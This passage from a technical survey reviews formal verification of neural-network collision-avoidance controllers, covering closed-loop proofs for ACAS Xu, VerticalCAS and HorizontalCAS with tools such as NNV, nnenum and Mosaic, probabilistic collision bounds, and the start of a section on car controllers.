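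Both versions guarantee only agreement with the table. European regulators ask for evidence that a network represents its specification correctly, and a Safety Net provides it if the table is the specification. Agreement with the table does not prove that the system avoids collisions. The table's designers minimised an average penalty that trades safety off against unnecessary alerts, so even a perfect copy may allow some collisions that a different policy would have avoided. Checking for these would require a further proof. Because a Safety Net already rounds its inputs, a backward search like Bak and Tran's could test exactly the system that would fly.

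## ACAS Xu in chosen encounters: following aircraft forwards from small starting sets

Most closed-loop work on ACAS Xu runs forwards, the opposite direction from Bak and Tran's search. A researcher picks one encounter, lets the drone's starting position vary, and follows all the resulting flights to see whether any comes within 500 ft of the intruder. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten such encounters in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, as a closed-loop counterpart to the ten open-loop properties from *Reluplex*. Two different tools found the drone safe in all ten encounters.

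### The ten encounters

Both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speeds, so only five of the 45 networks run. The intruder flies straight. The drone's starting position may lie up to 5,000 ft to either side of a central point and up to 200 ft ahead of or behind it. Everything else about the start is fixed, including both aircraft's speeds and headings. The networks run every two seconds instead of every second.

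| Property | Where the intruder starts | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Closest approach if neither turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left abeam | 43,736 ft to the left | 954.6 | 1,050 | 100 s |
| 2. Intruder tail chase | 43,736 ft behind | 462.6 | 900 | 100 s |
| 3. Right gaining | 43,736 ft, behind and right | 100 | 200 | 388 s |
| 4. Left gaining | 43,736 ft, behind and left | 204.9 | 600 | 100 s |
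| 5. Left closing | 43,736 ft, ahead and left | 362.3 | 300 | 437 s |
| 6. Right abeam | 43,736 ft to the right | 609.3 | 750 | 100 s |
| 7. Right isosceles | 87,472 ft, ahead and right | 1,145.9 | 1,145 | 100 s |
| 8. Right closing | 43,736 ft, ahead and right | 636.2 | 450 | 100 s |
| 9. Drone tail chase | 43,736 ft ahead | 497.4 | 60 | 100 s |
| 10. Head-on | 120,000 ft ahead | 600 | 600 | 100 s |

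The times in the last column follow from the speeds and positions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not state the horizon of their proofs, but a proof that stopped before the closest approach would be of little use. The distance of 43,736 ft is the radius of a weak turn at 1,145 ft/s, the highest speed they consider. In every encounter except the head-on one, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules assign different altitudes to opposing traffic.

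The encounters are meant to end in a collision if neither aircraft turns. The encounter for Property 3 does not, because at the published speeds the aircraft would pass about 4,500 ft apart. A drone speed of 116 ft/s would put them on a collision course. In the other nine encounters, the share of the starting box that is dangerous varies a lot. When the intruder comes from directly left or right, every starting position leads to a near mid-air collision unless the drone turns. In the head-on encounter and the two tail chases, only positions within 500 ft of the intruder's line do, and these make up a tenth of the box. For the rest of the box, the proof shows only that the networks do not steer a safe drone into danger. Bak and Tran's tail chase shows that such steering can happen.

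### Star sets

To follow a box of starting positions, a tool needs a way to represent sets that stays accurate while the drone turns. Upright boxes become too large. Suppose the intruder's possible positions, as seen from the drone, fill a square. When the drone turns, the square rotates in its view, and the smallest upright box around the rotated square is larger than the square itself. If the tool draws a new box around the previous one every second during a 60-second weak turn, each side ends up about 4.6 times too long, although the real set is still a square of the original size.

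A star set avoids this padding. It consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

For the drone's starting box, v₁ is 5,000 ft long and points right, v₂ is 200 ft long and points forwards, and the constraints keep both coefficients between −1 and 1. A tool can rotate, stretch or shift the set exactly by transforming c and the vectors and leaving the constraints unchanged. It cuts the set along a straight line by adding a constraint.

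These operations also suffice for a network of rectified linear units, because each neuron acts linearly on any set in which its input keeps the same sign. If the sign changes within the set, the tool can split the set where the input is zero and treat each part exactly, or keep the set whole and accept some padding. Splitting at many of a network's 300 neurons could produce an enormous number of pieces, so nnenum, one of the two tools, starts with padding and splits only where the padded answer is inconclusive.

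The harder step is computing the network's inputs from the aircraft's positions. The inputs are a distance and two angles, which require a square root and an arctangent, and these functions are not linear. NNV, the other tool, adds the three inputs to the state as variables with their own differential equations, then passes the nine-variable system to CORA, a reachability tool for such equations. nnenum keeps six variables, simulates flights from within each set and fits a linear approximation to them. This is much faster, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no bound on the error of the fit. They infer that the error is small because the computed sets look like the simulated flights, so nnenum's results are not strictly proofs.

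### When one set yields several advisories

Near a boundary between two advisories, part of a set may get "clear of conflict" and the rest "weak right", so the tool has to follow each possibility separately.

NNV makes one copy of the set for each possible advisory and records which advisory each copy belongs to. It then moves each copy according to its advisory and passes it to the matching network. If every set yields two advisories, this gives 512 sets at the tenth step. Without the record, NNV would also have to consider pairs of sets and advisories that never occurred together, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues calculate that the number of sets would reach 781,250.

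Each copy is still too large, because it includes states that would have received a different advisory. When the quick analysis finds more than one advisory, nnenum instead cuts the set where the advisory changes, so each piece has only one advisory. It also cuts where an angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, a jump that Bak and Tran suspect caused one of their crashes. The number of pieces stays manageable because a small piece is less likely to cross the next boundary.

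### What the tools proved, and where NNV ran out of memory

nnenum needed 172 seconds per property on average, and NNV needed 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the gap as about four orders of magnitude, but a factor of 820 is closer to three. They attribute it mainly to CORA's nonlinear equations and to the way the tools divide the starting box. NNV divides it in advance, whereas nnenum cuts only when it has to.

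The drone usually turns away from the side the intruder approaches from. In the head-on encounter it always turns right. When overtaking a slow intruder, it turns left if it starts more than about 2,000 ft left of the centre, and right otherwise.

An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (2021), shows how over-approximation limited NNV. nnenum could already handle the full box, but for NNV the team let the position vary by only 100 ft in each direction, a hundredth of the full box's area. They also moved the starting point forward along the flight, to a moment when the drone would still fly straight for at least two more steps. In the intruder tail chase, NNV's sets still kept splitting until the computer ran out of memory, so the team let only the sideways position vary.

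The two tools do not always produce the same flight path for the drone. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran both simulators from the same 1,000 random starting positions for each property. In eight properties, the drone's positions differed by less than a foot. In property 2 they differed sideways by 243 ft on average, with a maximum of over 1,000 ft, and in property 10 by 72 ft on average. In both cases the tools issue different advisories at one step, and the flight paths separate from there. The researchers suspect that the cause is different equation solvers or small differences between the aircraft models. The tools therefore verified slightly different systems in these two encounters, and the computer on a real drone could differ from both.

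Simulation is also a stronger alternative to proof here than in Bak and Tran's problem. By the team's own figures, one could simulate about half a million flights in the 172 seconds nnenum took, or one for every 8 square feet of the starting box. NNV's 39 hours would allow 114 for every square foot. A grid that dense would miss only tiny crash regions. Because only two numbers vary, a proof adds certainty but probably little practical information.

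### Intruders from all around, and the moments between checks

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start from a much more varied set. The intruder may appear anywhere on a circle of 8,000 ft around the drone, on any heading that points into the circle. The drone flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. A run ends when the intruder leaves the circle, and the horizon is 20 seconds.

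Their method uses plain boxes, each paired with one advisory, but it covers every instant instead of only the moments of decision. For each one-second step, it computes a tight box around the states at the end of the step and a larger box around all the states during it, then checks the larger box against the crash set. The controller has one second to compute, so the drone acts on each advisory one second after the measurement it is based on. To limit the number of boxes, the method merges the closest ones.

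A single box around the whole starting set is too coarse to prove anything. The team therefore divided the set into 198,764 cells, analysed each separately, then halved any cell whose proof failed and tried again. In slides on the same work, Clavière and colleagues report a proof for 90.3% of the starting set. Most of the failed proofs involve intruders approaching from the left.

The other 9.7% may contain real failures of the networks as well as false alarms caused by the boxes. It must also contain some inevitable collision states. If the intruder appears dead ahead and flies straight at the drone, the aircraft come within about 485 ft of each other even with the best response, a strong turn that begins one second later and continues throughout.

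Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use this study to argue for star sets. They write that intervals could verify only 75% of the area when the intruder approaches from the side, whereas star sets verified all of it. But their encounters begin at least five times further out, which gives the drone far more time to turn. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from star sets.

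The starting set also leaves out encounters in which the drone overtakes a slower aircraft, because that aircraft enters the circle from the front with its own heading pointing outward. If it is directly ahead, the gap closes at only 100 ft/s, so a collision would come about 75 seconds after it enters the circle, long after the time horizon ends.

### Verse: learning how flights spread

*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, still uses nnenum to analyse the networks, but analyses the flight with Verse, a Python library for modelling several vehicles that make decisions. Verse simulates some flights, estimates from them how quickly neighbouring flights drift apart, and widens each simulated flight into a tube. This suits complicated aircraft models because it relies more on simulations than on equations, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic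 because the estimated rate of drift could be too low.

They tested two encounters, both with the drone starting somewhere on a line 2,000 ft long. In the first, the drone flies at 148 ft/s and the intruder at 579 ft/s for 96 seconds. None of the tubes crosses the intruder's path, and the team calls the encounter safe. In the second, the drone flies at 690 ft/s and the intruder at 1,147 ft/s for 100 seconds, and about half the tubes cross the intruder's path.

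Whether the tube crosses the path is a poor test of safety. Two aircraft can safely pass through the same point at different times, so the second result does not show that the drone can crash. The lack of crossings in the other encounter does not show safety either, because a tube that stays off the path may still come within 500 ft of it.

### A benchmark that builds up to the full problem

In 2023 Sheikhi and Bak proposed eight tests at ARCH, a workshop that also runs an annual competition for verification tools. Each test begins with the intruder 60,760 to 63,160 ft away, just outside the networks' range, and lets a different set of quantities vary over their full ranges. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of each test.

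| Test | What varies | Crashes per million, intruder flying straight | Crashes per million, intruder in a constant strong left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 2,333 | 3,685 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 5,203 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 21,898 |
| T4 | position and heading | 687 | 2,125 |
| T5 | position and intruder's speed | 258 | 2,597 |
| T6 | both speeds and heading | 22 | 1,680 |
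| T7 | position and both speeds | 4 | 766 |
| T8 | everything | 8 | 411 |

The paper labels its rates as percentages in the column headings but as counts per million in the captions. The table above presents them as percentages because a count of 0.2333 crashes is impossible. Bak and Tran's rate of about 11 per million for almost the same problem as T8 supports this reading.

These figures are for level flight. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and the intruder flew straight, the simulations produced only eight crashes, three in T4 and five in T5.

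The narrow tests produce more crashes than the full problem because of the values Sheikhi and Bak fixed for the other quantities. In T1 the drone flies at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 1,019 ft/s, which are similar to the speeds in the crashes Bak and Tran found. Every test contains crashes in level flight, so a sound tool can find a counterexample or prove safety for part of the range, but it cannot prove a whole test safe. The ten properties of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues have the opposite weakness, since a broken tool that reported everything as safe would pass them all.

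Sheikhi and Bak also propose variants with weaker assumptions:

- The intruder turns, either at a constant rate or freely.
- The measured positions are off by 100 ft.
- A weak turn is anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second, and a strong one from 2.8 to 3.2.
- The drone responds up to a quarter of a second late.
- Each aircraft follows a detailed F-16 model with 16 variables.

They report results only for intruders that fly straight or turn at a constant rate. In T8, a constant turn makes crashes 50 to 75 times as frequent, depending on the turn's direction and strength. The proofs for these networks assume that the intruder flies straight, so they don't cover most of the crashes. If the intruder may turn freely, safety is an open question only when the intruder is slower than the drone.

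### What success on a small set is worth

The ten proofs show very little about the full operating range. Both tools found the tail chase in Property 2 safe, but its intruder flies only about twice as fast as the drone. In Bak and Tran's tail chase, which ends in a crash, the intruder flies almost ten times as fast as the drone.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues generated their encounters in a way that makes such a crash hard to find. Six of the ten start 43,736 ft apart with 100 seconds to a collision, which fixes the relative speed at 437 ft/s. The intruder in Bak and Tran's tail chase is 986 ft/s faster than the drone, so no encounter with that starting distance and time to collision could include it. None of the ten combines a drone below 200 ft/s with an intruder above 900 ft/s, the speeds at which the simulated crashes cluster. The team says that the ten properties are not meant to cover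 the whole range.

Covering it with small boxes would take nnenum about 40 years on one machine. The ring in which Sheikhi and Bak's intruders start has about 234 times the area of one of the boxes above. With Bak and Tran's coarse division into 240 headings, 11 drone speeds and 12 intruder speeds, that makes 7.4 million boxes, at 172 seconds each. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a range of speeds adds no computing time. If the intruder's speed is uncertain by 100 ft/s, its position after 100 seconds is uncertain by 10,000 ft, and the sets would split far more often.

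Small starting sets are much better for comparing tools. Two tools given the same box can differ only in their methods and models, so their running times are comparable. A developer can also measure progress by widening the box until a tool fails. NNV went from a 200 ft square in 2021 to the full box in the later paper. Because both tools ran the same encounters, the team discovered that the tools' simulators disagreed in properties 2 and 10. With only one tool, the team would have had two proofs and no reason to doubt the model behind them.

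## VerticalCAS: climb and descend advisories, and safety without a time limit

ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, tells a pilot to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu steers a drone left or right. VerticalCAS is a simplified, open-source imitation of an early ACAS Xa prototype, written so that others could test verification methods on it. Its physics is simpler than the physics of turning aircraft, and two teams have used it to attempt proofs that hold for encounters of any length. Julian and Kochenderfer proved one set of networks safe in 2019. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked eight larger networks and found that six of them can issue advisories that lead to a near mid-air collision.

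### Nine advisories and a countdown

VerticalCAS chooses an advisory once a second based on five quantities: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system), the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and a countdown τ. Unlike in ACAS Xu, τ is the time until the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

| Advisory | Vertical speed required | Minimum acceleration until the aircraft complies |
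|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" | any | none |
| "Do not climb" or "do not descend" | zero, or in the permitted direction | g/4 |
| "Descend" or "climb" | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/4 |
| "Strengthen descent" or "strengthen climb" to 1,500 | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/3 |
| "Strengthen descent" or "strengthen climb" to 2,500 | at least 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

The last four rows each contain two advisories, making nine in all. The previous advisory limits the next one, so the system cannot go directly from "clear of conflict" to a strengthened climb. As with ACAS Xu, the developers computed a table of scores and trained one network for each previous advisory to reproduce it.

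The crash set contains the states in which τ is zero and the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically. Once τ reaches zero, the danger lasts until the aircraft separate horizontally again. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft circle in a second, but two flying in the same direction at the same speed may never separate. The closing speed is not an input to the networks, so a cautious analysis has to require vertical separation forever.

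### Safe and safeable advisories

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) looked for a property of a single network output that would guarantee safety over a whole encounter. They started from Jeannin and colleagues' analysis of the original ACAS X tables.

An advisory is safe in a given state if the ownship avoids the intruder by following that advisory for the rest of the encounter. If the ownship's climb rate is v, the advisory's target is w and the acceleration is a, then after τ seconds the ownship has climbed

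- aτ²/2 + vτ while it is still accelerating,
- wτ − (w − v)²/(2a) once it has reached the target.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the advisory is "climb". The ownship accelerates at about 8 ft/s² to a target climb rate of 25 ft/s. With six seconds left, it climbs 111 ft and clears the intruder, but with five seconds left it climbs only 86 ft, so the advisory is unsafe.

This definition is too strict for a system that can change its advisory every second. Suppose the intruder flies level 700 ft above the ownship, with 30 seconds left. If the ownship followed a climb advisory for all 30 seconds, it would rise 711 ft and collide with the intruder. But if the system reversed to a descent after one second, the aircraft would miss each other by more than 1,000 ft. Julian and colleagues call an advisory safeable if, after the ownship has followed it for one second, the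 strongest reversal or the strongest strengthening would still prevent a collision. If the encounter begins in a state that has a safeable advisory, and the system gives one whenever one exists, then one will always exist and the aircraft will never collide.

The remaining task is to search for states in which a network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. The boundaries of these regions are parabolas, and the verifier Reluplex accepts only straight lines, so the team replaced each curve with line segments. They then cut the regions into 42,032 slices, each covering a small range of τ and of climb rate. In 11 hours, Reluplex found a violation in 3,957 slices, or 9.4% (the paper misprints this as 9.14%). About two thirds of the violations were "clear of conflict" advisories. In a further test, the number of violations was the same with finer segments and with segments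 on the other side of the curve, so the line segments did not cause the violations.

Many of these violations are weak evidence about the network's quality. In some situations, the region where "climb" is unsafeable touches the region where "descend" is unsafeable at a single point. To pass, the network would have to switch between the two advisories exactly at that point, and a trained network always switches slightly off it. Julian and colleagues proposed a weaker test that leaves out states with only one safeable advisory. The test also includes states that may never occur, because it does not check whether the network's earlier advisories would let an encounter reach them.

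### Chaining cells into encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer's method considers only the states that an encounter can reach. For this, they trained smaller networks, with five layers of 25 neurons instead of six layers of 45, and assumed that the intruder flies level. With that assumption, the networks have three inputs: relative altitude, the ownship's vertical speed and τ.

They divided the space of inputs into 653,600 cells, with the smallest ones near the intruder's altitude. The analysis then builds a map of everything that can happen:

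1. For each cell and each of the nine networks, the verifier ReluVal finds every advisory that the network might give anywhere in the cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time.
2. For each possible advisory, the program computes bounds on where the aircraft could be one second later, and links the cell to every cell that these bounds touch.
3. Starting from all the cells at τ = 40 seconds, the program follows the links, one second at a time. At every step it also adds the cells at the edge of the altitude range, since an intruder could arrive from above or below.

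The method over-approximates in two ways. It assumes that any advisory found in a cell can occur anywhere in that cell, and that reaching part of a cell means reaching all of it. To limit the over-approximation, the program uses a relation between altitude and speed. If h is the intruder's relative altitude and v is the ownship's climb rate, then 2h + v at the end of a one-second step equals 2h − v at the start, whatever the pilot's acceleration. A plain box would lose this relation, so it would include aircraft that had climbed quickly without gaining speed.

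When τ reached zero, no reachable cell lay within 390 ft of the intruder. The program continued, and after another 29 seconds the set of reachable cells stopped changing. Every later step would give the same set, so the proof has no time limit. It also depends little on what happens between the checks, because vertical speed in the analysis is at most 2,500 ft/min, or 42 ft/s, and the ownship cannot cross a band 200 ft deep in one second.

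This first proof assumes that a pilot who has to climb or descend accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s², or 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the assumption until the proof failed:

| Permitted deviation (ft/s²) | Acceleration in a normal climb (ft/s²) | Smallest separation when τ reaches zero (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | 215 | yes |
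| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | 12 | no |

With a deviation of 5 ft/s², the proof covers a wider range of accelerations in a climb or descent than the designers assumed when they computed the table. For "clear of conflict", however, the designers let the pilot accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s², and the proof covers only up to 8 ft/s². The proof fails at a deviation of 6 ft/s², but this may be a false alarm.

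Delayed pilot responses are a bigger problem. If the pilot may respond up to three seconds late, the program finds many reachable collisions even with exact accelerations. For example, the system advises a descent because the intruder is slightly above, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship climbs through the intruder's altitude, the system reverses its advice, and the same thing can happen again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal in the same encounter, and the proof then succeeded.

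### HorizontalCAS: a much thinner margin

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the same method to HorizontalCAS, their system related to ACAS Xu, with the ownship flying at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. Turning makes the equations nonlinear, and bounds computed from distances and angles were too loose, so they trained networks that take the intruder's x and y coordinates. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries.

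With exact turn rates and an intruder that flew straight, the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 ft apart, and the reachable set settled 115 seconds after τ reached zero. But even a small deviation in the turn rates made a collision reachable. The team then lowered the penalty for alerts in the original table and retrained the networks, which made them warn earlier and more often. The new networks passed the safety check with a deviation of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft. For comparison, the designers' model lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second.

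Two further attempts failed. With both aircraft at the same speed, the padding allowed the intruder to gradually move closer than it really could, until it reached the ownship. With errors of up to 5% in the measured position, many cells could produce both "strong left" and "strong right", so the analysis had to allow for the system alternating between them until the aircraft met.

Verification researchers often test whether a network is locally robust, meaning that a tiny change in its input does not change its advisory, but a system can be safe without this property. In 2020, Irfan and colleagues used ReluVal to study networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The networks were not always locally robust, yet the closed loop never reached a collision. This can happen because near the boundary between two advisories, either one may be good enough, and the system can correct itself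 a second later.

### A controller envelope that is safe for all time

Teuber and colleagues start from a safety proof that contains no neural network, instead of following encounters step by step. The proof is about a controller envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state but not which of them to take. For the braking car, such an envelope always permits full braking, and permits holding the speed only if the car could still stop in time a second later.

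They write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a computer makes decisions and physics does the rest. (It also underlies the proof for a neural network that drives on a highway, which a later section covers.) A safety claim in this logic has the form

start → [(controller; motion)*] safe

In words, if the system starts in a permitted state, it is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and then the vehicle moves. The star stands for this repetition, which has no upper limit, so the guarantee has no time limit. The motion follows differential equations and may stop at any instant before the controller's next turn. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, point out that safety at every possible stopping time amounts to safety throughout the motion.

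The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true through every round of control and motion, and rules out a crash. For the car, the invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance. A human usually must find the envelope and its invariant, although *CESAR* (2023) describes a program that derives them automatically for some systems, such as a train that must stop before the end of its track.

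### One question about the network

Suppose a neural network replaces the envelope. If every action the network takes is one that the envelope permits, then every run of the new system is also a run of the old one, and the safety proof carries over. Teuber and colleagues call their version of this argument VerSAILLE. An existing program, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that states which actions are permitted in which states. The remaining question concerns a single evaluation of the network:

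Is there a state that satisfies the invariant in which the network chooses an action that the envelope forbids?

If a sound verifier finds no counterexample, the closed loop is safe for all time. The network's behavior outside the invariant doesn't matter, because the system never leaves it.

The question is hard for existing tools, which accept only linear conditions joined in a simple way. An aircraft's path under constant acceleration is a parabola, so the condition for VerticalCAS is not linear. It also combines up to 112 comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Splitting it up in the obvious way could produce 39 trillion simple cases for one network. The team's method, Mosaic, first divides the inputs into regions and collects the forbidden outputs for each region in one query, which reduces the number of cases to about 19,000.

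Mosaic also encloses each curve between straight lines so that the verifier nnenum can analyse the network. This can produce false alarms where the lines differ from the curve. To remove them, Mosaic takes the region around each alarm where no neuron switches on or off, so the network is linear there. An exact solver can then test the original curved condition with only a few variables, instead of one for each of 270 neurons. Mosaic is therefore sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

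Teuber and colleagues compared their program with four closed-loop tools on a cruise-control network, giving those tools only 0.009% of the states to check. NNV proved these states safe for a tenth of a second, and the other three tools gave no answer. Teuber's program first found that the network output forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. After two rounds of extra training on these inputs, the program proved the network safe for all time outside a small region very close to the car in front, where an emergency brake could take over.

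### Six of eight networks fail

For VerticalCAS, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. They examined networks with six layers of 45 neurons. They assumed that the intruder flies level, up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship, that the ownship climbs or descends at up to 6,000 ft/min, and that 6 to 40 seconds remain until the loss of horizontal separation. The table lists the networks by the previous advisory, which determines which network runs.

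| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | Time to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not climb" | proved safe | 21 min | – |
| "Do not descend" | proved safe | 17 min | – |
| "Descend" | unsafe | 5.5 h | 2 min |
| "Climb" | unsafe | 5.2 h | 5 min |
| "Strengthen descent" to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.1 h | 58 min |
| "Strengthen climb" to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.9 h | 22 min |
| "Strengthen descent" to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.7 h | 83 min |
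| "Strengthen climb" to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.5 h | 32 min |

The whole analysis took about 28 hours on a laptop processor. Most of that time went into finding every violation instead of stopping at the first, which gives developers a complete list of the regions where a network needs retraining or a backup. The "do not climb" network passed only with the exact solver, because the straight-line approximation alone had raised false alarms.

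Both proofs leave out "clear of conflict", the advisory that caused most of the violations in Julian and colleagues' study. There is also no result for the ninth network, which runs after "clear of conflict" and so handles the first alert of an encounter. Each proof covers only the advisories that one network issues. If the "do not climb" network advises a climb, the "climb" network takes over a second later, and that network failed. The guarantee therefore seems to cover a whole encounter only if none of the failing networks is used. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found collisions after "do not climb" and "do not descend" too.

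These failures do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which covered different networks and starting states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from 40 seconds out, or from the edge of the altitude range, whereas Teuber and colleagues allow any state inside the invariant, whether or not an encounter could reach it. The envelope also has to hold for any pilot who meets the minimum accelerations.

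### From a forbidden advisory to a collision

An advisory outside the envelope does not necessarily lead to a collision. Many other rules are also safe, and a less cautious one may allow the advisory. The next advisory, a second later, may correct the mistake. The violation may also be in a state that never occurs.

Teuber and colleagues therefore looked for actual collisions. For each of the six failing networks, they give at least one example flight that begins inside the invariant, where a collision is still avoidable, and ends in a near mid-air collision. In the flight they describe most fully, the ownship has been following an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises it to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and six seconds later the aircraft are too close.

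A late reversal is dangerous because the aircraft must stop its current climb or descent before it can move the other way. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/min gains 150 ft in six seconds, enough to clear an intruder flying level at the aircraft's starting altitude. If the aircraft instead reverses with an acceleration of g/3, it spends more than two seconds stopping the climb and over two more building up the descent. After six seconds it is only about 33 ft below where it began. In five of the six published examples with a level intruder, the network reverses the previous advisory in this way. In the sixth, the aircraft is already descending and the network tells it to strengthen the descent.

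These flights show that the networks give bad advice in states where good advice exists. They are weaker evidence about real encounters because each flight begins with the earlier advisory already in force. Someone would still have to show that the networks bring an aircraft into such a state from 40 seconds out, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu by tracing crashes back to the edge of the system's range.

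Simulation can also make a network look safer than it is. The same team trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it did not crash once in 30,000 simulated time steps. Their program then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator had drawn each gust at random, so dangerous sequences of gusts almost never came up.

### Rounding errors

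The safety theorem treats a network as a function of real numbers, but an onboard computer rounds the result of each operation. When a state lies at the edge of the invariant, or two advisories have nearly the same score, a rounding error could change an allowed action into a forbidden one. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the method to cover such errors by describing control as a game between two players. The Demon chooses the control actions, and the Angel disturbs the sensor readings, the actuators and the computation. A proof that the Demon can always keep the system safe also covers an implementation whose errors stay within the limits set for the Angel.

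### Checking only the critical states

For most of an encounter, it makes little difference what a collision-avoidance system does in the next second. Genin, Papusha and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, use this to reduce the number of states that a verifier has to check. They sort states into four groups:

- In a safeable state, the ownship can still avoid the intruder on the next step, whatever it does now.
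- In a critical state, it can do so only if it chooses the right action now.
- In an unsafe state, no action guarantees that it can avoid the intruder.
- In a failed state, a collision is happening or unavoidable.

(Julian and colleagues apply "safeable" to advisories, but here it describes states.) A run that starts in a safeable or critical state can enter an unsafe one only through a wrong choice in a critical state. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, it avoids all collisions in such runs.

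Genin and colleagues tried this on a simpler game than VerticalCAS. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speeds, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the ownship but can accelerate only three quarters as hard, so it is reasonable to require the ownship to stay safe against every possible intruder. The policy was a network with two layers of 16 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning.

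Only 185,000 of the 23.2 million cubes in the state space contained critical states, which eliminated more than 99% of the work. The solver proved 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, about 12%, and found counterexamples in over 90% of the others. In random simulations, only 9.9% of encounters entered a critical cube. This may explain why such a policy can look good in testing, but the low rate offers no protection against an intruder that deliberately steers toward critical states.

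Teuber and colleagues could not test their method on the same network because Genin and colleagues had not published it. Instead, they applied Genin and colleagues' approximation technique and software to their own unsafe cruise-control network, and the solver had not finished after 50 hours. The reduction to critical states does not depend on that solver, though, so a faster verifier could use it.

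### An upper bound on the chance of a collision

All the methods above treat an extremely unlikely collision the same as a likely one. If the model allows the pilot and the intruder enough freedom, some sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, and the proof fails. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead computes an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision in VerticalCAS.

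In the model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at g/8, accelerate downwards at g/8 or keep its vertical speed. The ownship responds to each advisory one second late. When the advisory is to climb, it accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 50%, upwards at g/2 with probability 30%, and in the wrong direction with probability 20%.

The method again divides the states into cells and uses ReluVal to find the set A(c) of advisories that are possible in each cell c. Cells in the crash set have probability 1. For every other cell, the program computes

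P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ(a) of P(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ(a) contains the cells that this combination might lead to. The result is an upper bound because the first maximum is taken over every advisory that the network could give in the cell, and the second over every cell that the aircraft could reach.

This bound is useless when the cells are coarse. In a simplified test with the intruder always descending at 90 ft/s, the first attempt gave a bound of 1 for encounters starting 40 seconds out. Katz and colleagues then split cells wherever the possible outcomes differed a lot in risk, which lowered the bound to 0.0268. The splitting increased the number of cells from 340,000 to 12 million, about 5% of what a uniformly fine grid would need.

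The calculation for the full model took ten days on nine processor cores. From any state with 40 seconds left, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 ft lower. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

A collision risk of up to 6% would be unacceptable in an airliner, but this figure depends more on the assumed pilot than on the networks. Random simulations with the same pilot gave similar though slightly lower probabilities, and so did the original table. The bound is for the worst starting state, so it can't be compared with the rate of about one in 10,000 encounters that an earlier study found for ACAS Xu by sampling typical flights. It also covers only the moment when τ reaches zero, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers the whole time the aircraft stay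 close. During development, the calculation exposed an error in the limits the team had used to generate the networks' policy.

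## Road cars: emergency braking, cruise control and a highway driver

When one car follows another in a lane, the geometry is simpler than for two aircraft because only the gap and the two speeds matter. A crash means the gap has closed. The hard part is modeling the vehicle ahead, and three studies of learned car controllers rest on very different assumptions about what it may do.

| System | Vehicle ahead | What counts as unsafe | Time covered |
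|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking (2019) | stands still | too little time left for a full stop | 3.3 seconds |
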